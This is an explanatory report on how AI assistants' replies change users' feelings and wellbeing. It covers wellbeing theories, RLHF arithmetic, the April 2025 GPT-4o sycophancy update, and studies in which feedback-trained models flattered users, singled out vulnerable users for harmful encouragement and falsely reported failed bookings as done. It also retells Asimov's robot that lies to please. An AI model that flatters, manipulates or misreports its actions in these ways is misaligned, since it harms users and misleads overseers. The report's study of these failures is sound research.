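# Side effects of helpful AI: predicting how an assistant's actions change people's mental states and wellbeing

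## What it means for help to have a side effect on someone's mind

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks for a user in ordinary language. Most current assistants run on a language model, which is an AI system trained on text. It produces replies and, with the right tools, can take actions such as sending email. People ask assistants for help with code and tax forms, but also with quarrels, break-ups and hard decisions. In these personal matters, a reply meant to help can change what someone feels, believes or wants in ways nobody intended. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have studied how far a helper can foresee such changes and what it should do when it cannot.

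"Liar!", a 1941 story that Asimov (1950) reprinted in *I, Robot*, is an early fictional treatment of the problem. It concerns Herbie, a robot that can read minds. Herbie obeys the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, is secretly in love with a younger colleague, Milton Ashe. Herbie tells her that Ashe loves her, and that the pretty woman she remembers visiting months ago was only his cousin. Calvin starts wearing make-up and seems happy, until Ashe mentions that he is about to marry the visitor. Herbie also tells Peter Bogert, an ambitious mathematician, that the plant's director has resigned and that Bogert will succeed him. Bogert then insults the director, who suspends him.

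Calvin works out that Herbie tells people what they want to hear because the First Law covers every kind of harm, and a mind-reading robot can see hurt feelings coming. Herbie knew their minds perfectly and predicted their immediate reactions correctly, since Calvin really was delighted, but its forecast left out everything that came after the conversation. At the end, Calvin points out that telling the two men what went wrong in Herbie's assembly will hurt their pride, and that withholding the answer will hurt them too. Herbie breaks down because a rule against all hurt gives no guidance when every option hurts. To choose, it would have needed some idea of which option would hurt less.

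### Definitions

A side effect on the mind is a change in someone's feelings, beliefs, wants or relationships that an action causes but is not meant to cause. AI safety researchers have mostly used "side effect" for physical accidents. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) repeats a well-known example from 2016, in which a household robot breaks valuable objects because it is rewarded for cleaning fast. Side effects on the mind can be good as well as bad.

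An effect is the difference between how a person fares with the action and how the same person would have fared without it. Write W(a, t) for how well someone is faring at time t if the assistant takes action a, and W(0, t) for how they would be faring at t if it had not. Then

effect of a at time t = W(a, t) − W(0, t).

This number is positive if the action was good for the person and negative if it was bad, and its size is how good or bad the action was. The horizon is how long after the action we keep counting its effects. Over one evening, Herbie's lie had a positive effect on Calvin's mood, but by the day Ashe announced his engagement, the effect had become negative. Much of the difficulty in estimating such effects arises because nobody observes both terms of the subtraction for the same person.

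### An invented example: the angry message

This case and its numbers are invented. A woman has been quarrelling with a close friend for two weeks, and she asks an assistant to write the friend an angry message. The assistant can write it, write something softer, or first ask her what she wants the message to achieve. She rates the reply immediately from 1 to 5. A questionnaire measures her wellbeing, meaning how well her life is going for her, from 0 to 100, where higher is better. On the day she asks, she scores 44. Without the assistant, she would have brooded for a while, sent a short, grumpy message, and slowly made up with the friend, and a month later she would have scored 60.

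| What the assistant does | Her rating at once | Her score a month later | Change since the day she asked | Effect (score minus 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the angry message | 5 | 48 | +4 | −12 |
| Writes a softer message | 4 | 64 | +20 | +4 |
| Asks what the message is for | 2 | 68 | +24 | +8 |

Her rating is an approval signal, an immediate sign that a person liked a response. Here it ranks the three replies in the opposite order to their effects. The change in her score since the day she asked is also misleading, because it is positive in every row. She was getting over the quarrel anyway, and the angry message reduced her recovery from 16 points to 4. Someone who only compared her scores before and after would conclude that the message had helped a little.

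These numbers were chosen to make the order reverse, so they don't show how often real ratings mislead. Changing one fact can also reverse the order again. If the friend has been exploiting her for years, the angry message may end a friendship she is better off without, and the thoughtful question may lead her not to send it.

Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, compare a similar pair of replies to a user who describes a conflict with another person. One system accepts the user's assumption that the other person meant harm and recommends confrontation. The other acknowledges the emotion, leaves open several interpretations of what happened and leaves the decision to the user. Economides and colleagues judge the second reply better, which is plausible, but the paper is conceptual and they did not follow any users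 to see how either reply turned out. The paper's main contribution is to propose that evaluators ask "what does interacting with this system do to the user?" alongside the usual questions about accuracy and safety.

### Four places where a forecast can fail

To answer that question before acting, an assistant must predict the action's effects. Gabriel and colleagues classify difficulty in judging whether an action will be of net benefit as a possible failure of skill, distinct from a capable system pursuing the wrong goal. An assistant with good aims can still get any of four things wrong.

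**The person's present state.** Herbie could read this directly. A real assistant has only what the woman typed, and she typed it while angry, about a quarrel of which it has heard one side. Gabriel and colleagues warn of systems that model their users too coarsely and treat them all alike. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) reports harms that can follow, drawn from a survey of 283 people who had lived with mental health difficulties and had had a bad psychological experience with a conversational AI. One described an assistant giving diet plans to someone with an eating disorder. The same plans might have done another user no harm. From the answers, the researchers listed 19 AI behaviours, 21 harmful impacts and 15 kinds of personal context, and they treat the context as part of what determines the impact.

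**What would have happened without the action.** The woman might have slept on it, phoned her sister, or written something far worse at midnight. Suppose the midnight message would have left her at 44 a month later. Then the assistant's angry draft, which leaves her at 48, has an effect of +4 instead of −12, even though her outcome with the draft is the same. The effect is the difference between two forecasts, so it contains the errors of both. If each forecast is typically off by 6 points (one standard deviation), independently of the other, the difference is typically off by √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 points. With bell-shaped errors, an assistant would then mistake a true effect of +4 for a negative one nearly a third of the time. A misreading that shifts both forecasts the same way matters less, because the shared error cancels in the subtraction.

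**The change the action causes.** A reply affects someone only through how that person interprets it. Economides and colleagues describe this process in steps. The user encounters the reply, including its content, tone and apparent certainty; interprets it in light of existing beliefs and mood; gives it more or less weight depending on how fluent and authoritative it seems; and uses it in a judgement or decision, which then influences the next exchange. Two people can respond differently at each step. The question "What do you want this message to achieve?" can seem kind to one reader and reproachful to another. In the quarrel, the friend also reads the message, and may find the softened version oddly unlike the woman who supposedly wrote it.

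Some effects fade, while others persist. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite psychological evidence that people get used to improvements, so a short-term gain in wellbeing may not last. In the 290 incidents that Chandra and colleagues analysed, the harm lasted a few days in 34% of cases, a few weeks in 28%, and up to a year or more in 8%. These figures rely on participants' memories, so they are only a rough guide to how long such harms last. They can't be used to estimate how common the harms are, because the survey included only people who had already had a bad experience.

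Help can also affect people other than the user. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) traces possible consequences from a single conversation to the user's habits, then to their relationships and finally to social norms. Using an assistant to rehearse a difficult talk can give someone more confidence in the real one, but handing every such problem to the assistant may weaken their ability to handle them. The paper reviews other people's studies, and its claims about whole societies are much more speculative than those about individuals. But it takes no speculation to see that help can affect someone the user knows. The friend in the example will receive the message and may be badly hurt by it, but the table has no row for the friend, who gives no rating.

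### What it is to fare better

This report has not yet defined "faring well." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes wellbeing as what is ultimately good for a person, rather than what is useful for getting something else, and sorts theories of it into three families. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people in a way that neither pleasure nor desire fully explains.

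The theories often agree, since friends are pleasant to have and most people want them. But they can disagree, as they do about the period when Calvin believed Herbie's lie. She felt better during that time, so a hedonist counts the lie as good for her up to the point when she found out. A desire theorist does not, because she wanted Ashe to love her, not just to believe that he did. For an objective list theorist who values knowledge, the false belief was itself a loss. If she had never found out, the theories would have disagreed about the lie's effect on her for the rest of her life. Robert Nozick's experience machine is a more extreme case. It would permanently give someone any experiences they liked, and they would believe the experiences were real. Nozick thought it would be a serious mistake to plug in, and hedonists have to explain why so many people agree with him.

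Desire theorists also disagree about which desires count. If only present desires count, sending the angry message is good for the woman, because it is what she most wants at that moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of an adolescent who is so furious with his mother that he wants to kill himself to spite her. He is clearly better off if he does not. Most desire theorists therefore consider desires across a whole life, but adding up the satisfied ones can count as a benefit something that seems to be none. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure and produces a strong craving for itself every morning. An addict satisfies a strong desire every day and seems to gain nothing. One solution is to give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, and another is to count the desires one would have if fully informed.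 By either standard, the woman's wish to keep her friend may outweigh her wish to be hurtful.

An assistant could thus predict every event correctly, and people could still disagree about whether the effect was good or bad. Suppose the message ends the friendship and the woman feels calmer for years afterwards. A hedonist would probably call the effect good. Someone who thinks friendship is valuable in itself might call it bad, or might ask whether the relationship was still a friendship.

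Researchers usually measure wellbeing with a questionnaire. The invented scores above are modelled on one of the most common, the World Health Organization's WHO-5 (WHO, 2024). Respondents rate how much of the time over the last two weeks they felt cheerful and in good spirits, felt calm and relaxed, felt active and vigorous, woke up fresh and rested, and had a daily life full of things that interest them. Each of the five answers scores from 0 ("at no time") to 5 ("all of the time"). The sum is multiplied by four to give a result from 0 to 100, and a result below 50 is a suggested cue to look further for a condition such as depression. *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being*, a study of hospital employees, gives 10 points as the smallest clinically important change. By that measure, the woman's loss of 12 points would be clinically important, but her possible gain of 8 would not.

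PHQ-2 is shorter still and covers depressive symptoms. According to *Gratitude and sleep disturbance in primary care patients*, people report how often in the past two weeks they had little interest or pleasure in doing things, and how often they felt down, depressed or hopeless. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 6, with higher scores meaning more frequent symptoms. The usual threshold for likely depression is 3, though some researchers prefer 2. Although PHQ-2 has only two questions, its scores correlated at 0.87 with those of the nine-question form it comes from among 1,619 German primary care patients.

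Both questionnaires are proxies, quantities that researchers measure in place of the one that matters, and neither is neutral between the theories. *Cross-National Validation of the WHO-5 Well-Being Index Within Adolescent Populations* classes WHO-5 as a measure of hedonic wellbeing, which is fair, since none of its five statements mentions friends, true beliefs or getting what one wants. Calvin would have scored well on it during her happy interval. Proxies that look more objective can also be poor guides to wellbeing. Gabriel and colleagues cite a study in which illness accounted for only 20% of the variation in the wellbeing that old people reported. Because of the two-week window, a questionnaire completed the morning after a conversation mostly describes the days before it.

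Even a complete theory of wellbeing would not settle what an assistant may do about people's wellbeing. As the Stanford entry notes, someone can hold that certain things are good for people whether they want them or not, and still oppose all paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. There are four competing views on what the assistant should do. The first is that it should follow people's own approval. Developers already build this in through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses like those people preferred. The second, which Anderson and colleagues defend for a mode that users can switch on, is that the assistant should aim at how people fare in the long run, even if that means telling them things they would rather not hear. The third is that its influence on the mind should have limits,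 because an assistant that changes what people want (an induced preference change) can end up satisfying wants it created. The fourth is that developers should treat an assistant like a new medicine, with randomised trials, which assign people to conditions by chance, and monitoring after release, because nobody can yet predict its effects well enough to skip these steps.

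## The view that people's own approval should guide the assistant

A woman has quarrelled with her friend and wants the assistant to write her an angry message. Someone who thinks approval should guide the assistant would have it write the message, perhaps with a warning that she may regret it, because the friendship and the decision are hers.

One argument for this view draws on John Stuart Mill's claim in *On Liberty* (1859) that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider can. The user remembers years of her friend's behaviour, while the assistant has only a few typed lines. To justify overruling her, the assistant would need to forecast the effects better than she can. The arithmetic in the previous section gives little reason to expect that it could, since even moderate errors would often lead it to mistake a small benefit for a harm.

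A second argument would hold even if the assistant forecast perfectly. Withholding the message for her own good is paternalism, and many people think it wrongs an adult when an outsider makes her private decisions, even good ones. The worry grows when one company trains an assistant that millions of people use. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI wants its models to follow instructions within fixed safety limits, not to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. If it trained them to obey only instructions it thought good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

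In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the company's internal slogan is "Treat our adult users like adults". He thinks adults should get flirtatious talk if they ask for it, and help with a story that depicts a suicide, although by default the model should not explain how to commit one. Users under 18 get neither. A month later, when critics attacked OpenAI's plan to allow erotica, Altman replied that the company is "not the elected moral police of the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Fortune*. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025), he also said that restrictions adopted out of concern for mental health had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" for many users who had no mental health problems. OpenAI has a financial motive to believe this, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

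Approval also has the practical advantage that developers can collect a lot of it immediately. A thumbs-up costs the company nothing and arrives seconds after the reply, whereas almost nobody completes a wellbeing questionnaire a month after asking an assistant for help.

But "approval" can mean either what the woman decides or how she rates a reply. The arguments from knowledge and paternalism are about decisions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a version the company has since replaced, protects decisions without using ratings. It lets the assistant politely object to a request that seems to be against the user's interests, provided it remains "respectful of the user's final decisions". If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the assistant may suggest what to say but must never message the colleague on its own. It must also stay within the tasks the user has agreed to, even when going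 further seems better for the user. Developers use ratings earlier, to train the model, and respect for someone's decisions is less obviously a reason to do that.

### How RLHF turns choices into training

RLHF starts with a language model that can already answer questions. The developer shows raters a prompt with two possible replies, and each rater picks the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, a second system that gives every reply a number, r, called its reward. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

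probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time. A reply wins about 73% of the time if its reward is 1 point higher than the other's, and about 88% of the time if it is 2 points higher. Fitting the reward model means finding the numbers that make the recorded choices most probable.

In the last step, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from where it began. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the result of this step for an idealised case in which training works perfectly:

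new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward).

Here β is how hard the developer optimises, and ∝ means that the results still need rescaling so that they add up to 1.

Suppose 100 raters compare each pair of replies to the woman with the quarrel, and their preferences follow the same order as her ratings. Of these raters, 73 prefer the angry message to the softer one, 73 prefer the softer message to the question, and 88 prefer the angry message to the question. Rewards of 2 for the angry message, 1 for the softer one and 0 for the question fit these choices almost exactly. Suppose also that the untrained model writes the angry message 20% of the time and gives each of the other replies 40% of the time. As in the original example, the effects a month later are −12 for the angry message, +4 for the softer one and +8 for the question.

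| | Angry message | Softer message | Question | Average reward | Average effect after a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.8 | +2.4 |
| Light training (β = 1) | 50% | 37% | 13% | 1.4 | −3.4 |
| Heavy training (β = 3) | 91% | 9% | under 1% | 1.9 | −10.5 |

Each row improves on the one above it by the developer's measure. The last column comes from the invented questionnaire scores, and no step of the training uses it. Information about wellbeing is lost when the rater chooses, because the developer records only a prompt, two replies and a choice. The woman's score next month can therefore influence training only if the rater foresaw it and cared about it. The reward model then learns to predict choices, and the language model learns to earn reward.

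The choice also doesn't show how she would have fared without help. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of the probabilities. Even if raters ranked replies perfectly by their effect on her, the developer couldn't tell whether the best reply was better than no reply. To find out, the developer would have to include "no reply" among the options.

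Real training is more complicated than this. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct and safe, and the raters are often paid workers with no stake in the quarrel.

### When approval teaches an assistant to please

The main objection to this view is that a model trained to win approval learns to please people. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with, affirming or flattering a user when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it. Shapira and colleagues worked out when training should have this effect. Under light optimisation, agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common if agreeing replies earn higher rewards on average than correcting ones. Heavy optimisation depends more on the highest rewards, so a few agreeing replies with exceptional scores can be enough to make agreement more common. The effect is also larger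 when the model's replies before training are split between agreeing and correcting, and it almost disappears when the model nearly always gives the same kind of answer.

To see how often rewards favour agreement, researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken opinion to each. For every prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, generating more replies and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy. On the rest, it made the model more truthful. So in this test, optimising for approval favoured correcting people more often than agreeing with them. But a rater could look up the answers to these questions, which isn't possible for a question like whether a friendship is worth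 saving.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies. That person is likely to share a mistake in the prompt, whereas an independent rater may not. If they are right, relying on users' own ratings would encourage more sycophancy than relying on independent ratings, which is a difficulty for the view that the user's own approval should guide the assistant.

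### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran in its assistant ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked good separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably increased the shift toward sycophancy. The model's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

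OpenAI had checked the update before releasing it. Results on its standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good test results and the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

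The user trial was badly suited to catching this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and how much people used the product. OpenAI had just begun rewarding the model for thumbs-up, so the trial was using a training target as a test, and good results were to be expected whether or not the replies did anyone any good.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In a statement on Tuesday, quoted in the post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its user forum, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems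 block a release even when user trials go well.

This is the company's own account. The company released the changes together, so the account can't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. It describes what the model did but doesn't measure how users fared afterwards.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already reported much worse behaviour, though with simulated users. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now very outdated model that its developer had trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked with users played by another language model, which also rated its replies good or bad. Williams and colleagues then trained the Llama model to produce more of the well-rated replies and repeated the process. Their method needs only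 a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on individual replies, whereas standard RLHF needs comparisons between two replies.

The experiments used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings. Some simulated users discussed a personal problem as they might with a therapist, and some asked the assistant to book something with a tool that failed. Others asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, or raised a political question. At first, every user was open to rewarding a bad reply. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging violence, theft and drug use in the therapy conversations. It also told users that failed bookings had gone through, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and agreed strongly with users' political views, however extreme.

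Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging them to steal, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy conversations with most users giving sensible feedback and only a minority rewarding encouragement to do something harmful. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In a trial with 1,000 users in the same proportions, about 20 would get harmful replies and reward them, but the average rating would not reveal the problem because the other 980 would get appropriate advice.

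The obvious remedies did not work well. Williams and colleagues mixed in conventional safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's results on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were poor at detecting the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users rewarded harm, the tests showed no difference between the trained model and the original. Williams and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, filter harmful conversations out of the training data. Filtering often helped, but none of the several versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, a model trained on filtered data stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking people out of booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

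When the researchers let the model reason in writing before it replied, it almost always justified its harmful replies by citing the user's wellbeing. The researchers point out that such reasoning may not show how a model reaches its answer. Still, a developer could not have taken this model's stated concern for users as evidence that it was helping them.

No real people took part in the experiment. The researchers' prompts determined which users would reward harm, so the results can't show how many people would do so in life. In the harmful-choices setting, users who followed the bad advice went on to have a good experience, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic. They reply that the 2% result makes most of these limitations unimportant, since it is enough for a few people to reward bad replies. That seems right, within limits. The experiment shows that training on user feedback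 can produce an assistant that harms a small minority unnoticed, but it doesn't show whether any commercial product has done so.

### Better ways of asking

A defender of approval can accept all this and say that users were asked the wrong question. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked a reply when they read it. People who argue for autonomy don't equate that with someone's considered view of how their life should go, so an assistant trained on thumbs-ups is not really deferring to its users.

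OpenAI now draws much the same distinction in its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the revision in October 2026, and *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the relevant passage. According to that passage, a model that optimises for "immediate approval" fails people in situations they did not foresee, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. Under the revision, the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, to consequences they have overlooked, or to a chance to think. For example, it can point out that the sender of an angry email may later regret it, but it must not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has made. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises the underlying value,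 human agency, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

These rules govern conversations, but the training signal would need to change as well. Developers could ask for approval later. In its April 2025 statement, OpenAI said it was revising its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. A month after the quarrel, the woman could say whether she was glad of the message. Her answer would reflect its later effects, but it still wouldn't show how she would have felt without it. She will have recovered a little by then and may well credit the message. Late ratings are also scarcer than instant ones, and the people who bother to answer may not be typical, so the developer gives up much of what made approval attractive.

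Developers could also collect ratings from people who did not write the prompt. Shapira and colleagues expect these raters to reward agreement less because they are less likely to share the prompt writer's mistakes. But a stranger who rates the angry message knows less about the friendship than the woman does, and her knowledge was a large part of the reason to defer to her.

Shapira and colleagues also propose correcting the reward instead of changing the raters. The developer subtracts a penalty whenever a reply agrees with a user who is wrong, just large enough that training does not increase such agreement. In the example with light training, the penalty lowers the angry message's reward by 1.38 points, and its share of replies returns to 20%. The softer message rises to 58% and the question falls to 22%. The average effect after a month is +1.7, compared with −3.4 without the penalty.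 It is still below the untrained model's +2.4 because raters continue to prefer the softer message to the more useful question. The penalty also requires someone to decide that the user is wrong, which is often easy for factual errors but in this quarrel means overruling the woman about her own friend, the subject she is supposed to know best.

The assistant could instead ask before it acts, and evidence from human helpers suggests that asking people works better than imagining their point of view. The 2025 Model Spec already required something similar for side effects. For instance, before deleting old emails, the assistant should offer to archive them so that the user can get them back. In the 2026 version, Mowshowitz notes, users can explicitly override this rule, which suits a policy of deference. Advance permission works well for emails because people know what deleting one involves,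 but it works less well for effects on the mind. The 2025 document's examples of side effects include spending money, sending messages and sharing private data, but no changes in what the user feels or wants. The woman can agree to a draft, but she can't easily agree in advance to being angrier with her friend a month from now, because neither she nor the assistant has thought of it.

Better questions thus make approval a closer measure of how people fare. They also give the developer more to decide, such as when to ask, whom to ask and what to tell people first. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new document's examples have such obvious answers that they teach a model little about difficult cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case while the woman is undecided, since waiting until morning does her almost no harm. It becomes difficult once she has slept on it, heard that she may regret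 sending the email, and still wants it sent. A defender of approval would have the assistant send it, even if the assistant's forecast is still −12.

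## The view that assistants should aim at long-term wellbeing

People who hold this view start from the forecast of −12. If the angry message will probably leave the woman worse off in a month, the assistant has a reason to argue against it, and its developer has a reason to train it on how people fare later instead of how they rate a reply. Anderson and colleagues compare the assistant to helpers people already trust. Good parents refuse some requests for candy and good therapists doubt some of what their clients say, and people trust them partly because they say unwelcome things.

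Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer at least one widely accessible mode that is trained and evaluated for long-term wellbeing, which users could choose to switch on. Providers would still train on immediate preferences for tasks such as coding and summarising, where users can usually judge the result right away. The new mode would be for relationships, habits and hard decisions, and would follow three principles: developers should reward later outcomes, such as less regret or steady progress toward a goal; users should choose the assistant's role; and the assistant should avoid paternalism by stating its aim, justifying any disagreement and letting the user overrule it.

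### Horizon, interests and role

Every training objective determines how far ahead results count, whose interests count, and what role the assistant plays. Anderson and colleagues argue that developers now make these choices by default. They say the defaults are to count results only until the end of the turn, consider only the current user's satisfaction, and have the assistant comply unless a safety rule prevents it.

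Anderson and colleagues illustrate why the time horizon matters with a user who keeps asking about ambiguous romantic signals. The comforting answer, that the other person is probably just busy, may be fine each time. But repeated for weeks, it can lead the user to put off looking honestly at the situation, and a rater who sees one reply at a time will never mark it down. Anderson and colleagues would judge the whole series of conversations by its eventual effect on the user.

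They would also add limits on harm to other people, so the assistant would have to consider how much an angry message would hurt the friend who receives it. Someone would still have to decide how much hurt is too much.

They suggest three roles: a concierge, which carries out requests; a collaborator, which thinks a problem through with the user; and a coach, which challenges the user when it matters. In the quarrel, the concierge writes the angry message, the collaborator might work with the woman on a softer one, and the coach asks what she wants the message to achieve. If a user keeps coming back for reassurance, the assistant could point out the pattern and ask whether they want a different mode. Anderson and colleagues think new buttons and labels wouldn't be enough, because a model trained for approval would keep departing from the role.

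A drawback of leaving the choice to users is that the people who would gain most from a coach may be the least likely to choose one. Tonight the woman will probably pick the concierge, because it will give her the message. Coach mode would help her most if she had switched it on in a calmer week.

### Tracing a result back to a reply

To train such a mode, the developer has to find out how users fared. Anderson and colleagues propose asking consenting users follow-up questions days or weeks later. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate the assistant, and would train on them only once researchers had validated them. Some of the questions could come from existing questionnaires. The PERMA Profiler covers several parts of a flourishing life, including relationships and meaning, and the Satisfaction with Life Scale measures how people judge their lives as a whole. Developers could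 add questions about the particular decision, such as whether the user regrets it.

Critics object that follow-ups are sparse and biased, and that collecting them could turn into surveillance. Anderson and colleagues accept much of this and ask companies to collect as little as possible. They add that companies already optimise for engagement, which also shapes people's lives, and that nobody audits its long-run effects.

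Even honest answers are hard to learn from. Suppose the woman receives 300 replies from the assistant over the month and then scores 64. The developer must work out from this one number which replies to encourage, although the woman's sleep, her job and her friend's mood also affected it. Working out which of many earlier actions produced a later result is called the credit-assignment problem.

Suppose, for illustration, that one kind of reply raises wellbeing scores by 4 points on average, while scores vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the developer would need to randomly assign about 400 users to get that reply and another 400 to get a different one. If the effect were 0.4 points, each group would need about 40,000 users. A thumbs-up, by contrast, is immediate and applies to a single reply. Anderson and colleagues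 expect training to favor whichever signal is plentiful, which is the wrong signal for wellbeing.

Of the three solutions they suggest, the easiest is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to see another person's side, or giving support without endorsing the user's version of events. Researchers would first have to check that these features predict how people fare later. The hardest is to collect data on real outcomes and compare whole series of conversations, preferring those that end in less regret.

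A value model, which predicts from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out, falls between these in cost. Suppose it predicts a score of 62 when the woman starts typing. The prediction falls to 57 after the assistant drafts the angry message, rises to 64 when it suggests waiting until morning, and reaches 66 when it helps her plan a phone call. The developer credits each step with the change that followed it, so the draft gets −5, the suggestion +7 and the plan +2. A month later, she scores 68 on the questionnaire, which adds a final +2. The credits total 6, which is the real score minus the first prediction. Since the assistant can't influence the first prediction, a worse month can't earn more total credit than a better one, even though a bad value model may credit the wrong step. That guarantee disappears if the developer skips the questionnaire and trains on the predictions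 alone.

### Judging with hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), avoid the month's wait by simulating what happens after a reply. Their method addresses a fault in ordinary RLHF, where a rater who judges a reply as soon as it arrives has to guess its consequences, and the reply can influence that guess. An assistant can therefore earn a better rating by raising the rater's hopes without improving the outcome.

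Their main experiment concerns shopping. A shopper needs, say, a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see eight features of each of three televisions, but the shopper can't. Training then goes as follows:

1. The shopper questions the assistant about the televisions.
2. The shopper buys one of them or buys nothing.
3. A language model acting as a "world model" simulates the consequences, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution. The developer can leave the conversation out of its instructions, so that the assistant's promises can't affect the simulation.
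4. An evaluator sees the consequences, compares the service with another assistant's, and picks the better one.
5. Training makes the preferred kind of service more likely.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out step 3, so the evaluator still has any hopes the assistant raised. In one example, a model trained that way told the shopper that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the model trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

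Liang and colleagues scored shoppers' actual outcomes on a scale they call true utility. Buying an unsuitable product scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and buying a suitable product scores up to 1, with less if a cheaper one would have done. The assistant was Llama-2-7B, a small and now very outdated model. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both the shopper and the world model, and provided the 10,000 comparisons used in training. After training on immediate ratings, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility was −0.71, so the average shopper would have done much better to buy nothing. After training with hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was +0.18.

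The researchers then tested a newer model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 real people. Each person received a requirement, questioned one of two versions of the assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers calculated the regret rate from these choices.

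| | Version trained on immediate ratings | Version trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would think the two versions were equally good. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can hide a large difference in how people fare, at least when the assistant knows facts that the user can't check. But the participants were shopping for an imaginary need with no money at stake. It is also much easier to establish whether a television has 8K resolution than whether a friendship was worth ending.

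The benefits of hindsight training on shopping also carried over slightly to other subjects. On one benchmark, a measure of how far a model's answers shift when a user's preferences change (lower is better) was 0.685 for the original model, 0.700 after ordinary training and 0.667 after hindsight training.

How far ahead the evaluator needs to see depends on how much later events matter. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on what hindsight of N steps can miss:

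largest possible error = γ^(N+1) × (best reward − worst reward) / (1 − γ).

γ is a number below 1 that sets how much each step counts compared with the one before. Suppose a step is a day, γ is 0.9, and each day's reward lies between 0 and 1. A perfect future is then worth 10. The error can be as large as 9 with no hindsight, and at most about 0.4 with thirty days of it. But the proof assumes that the consequences shown to the evaluator are accurate, and a simulated month may be nothing like the real one.

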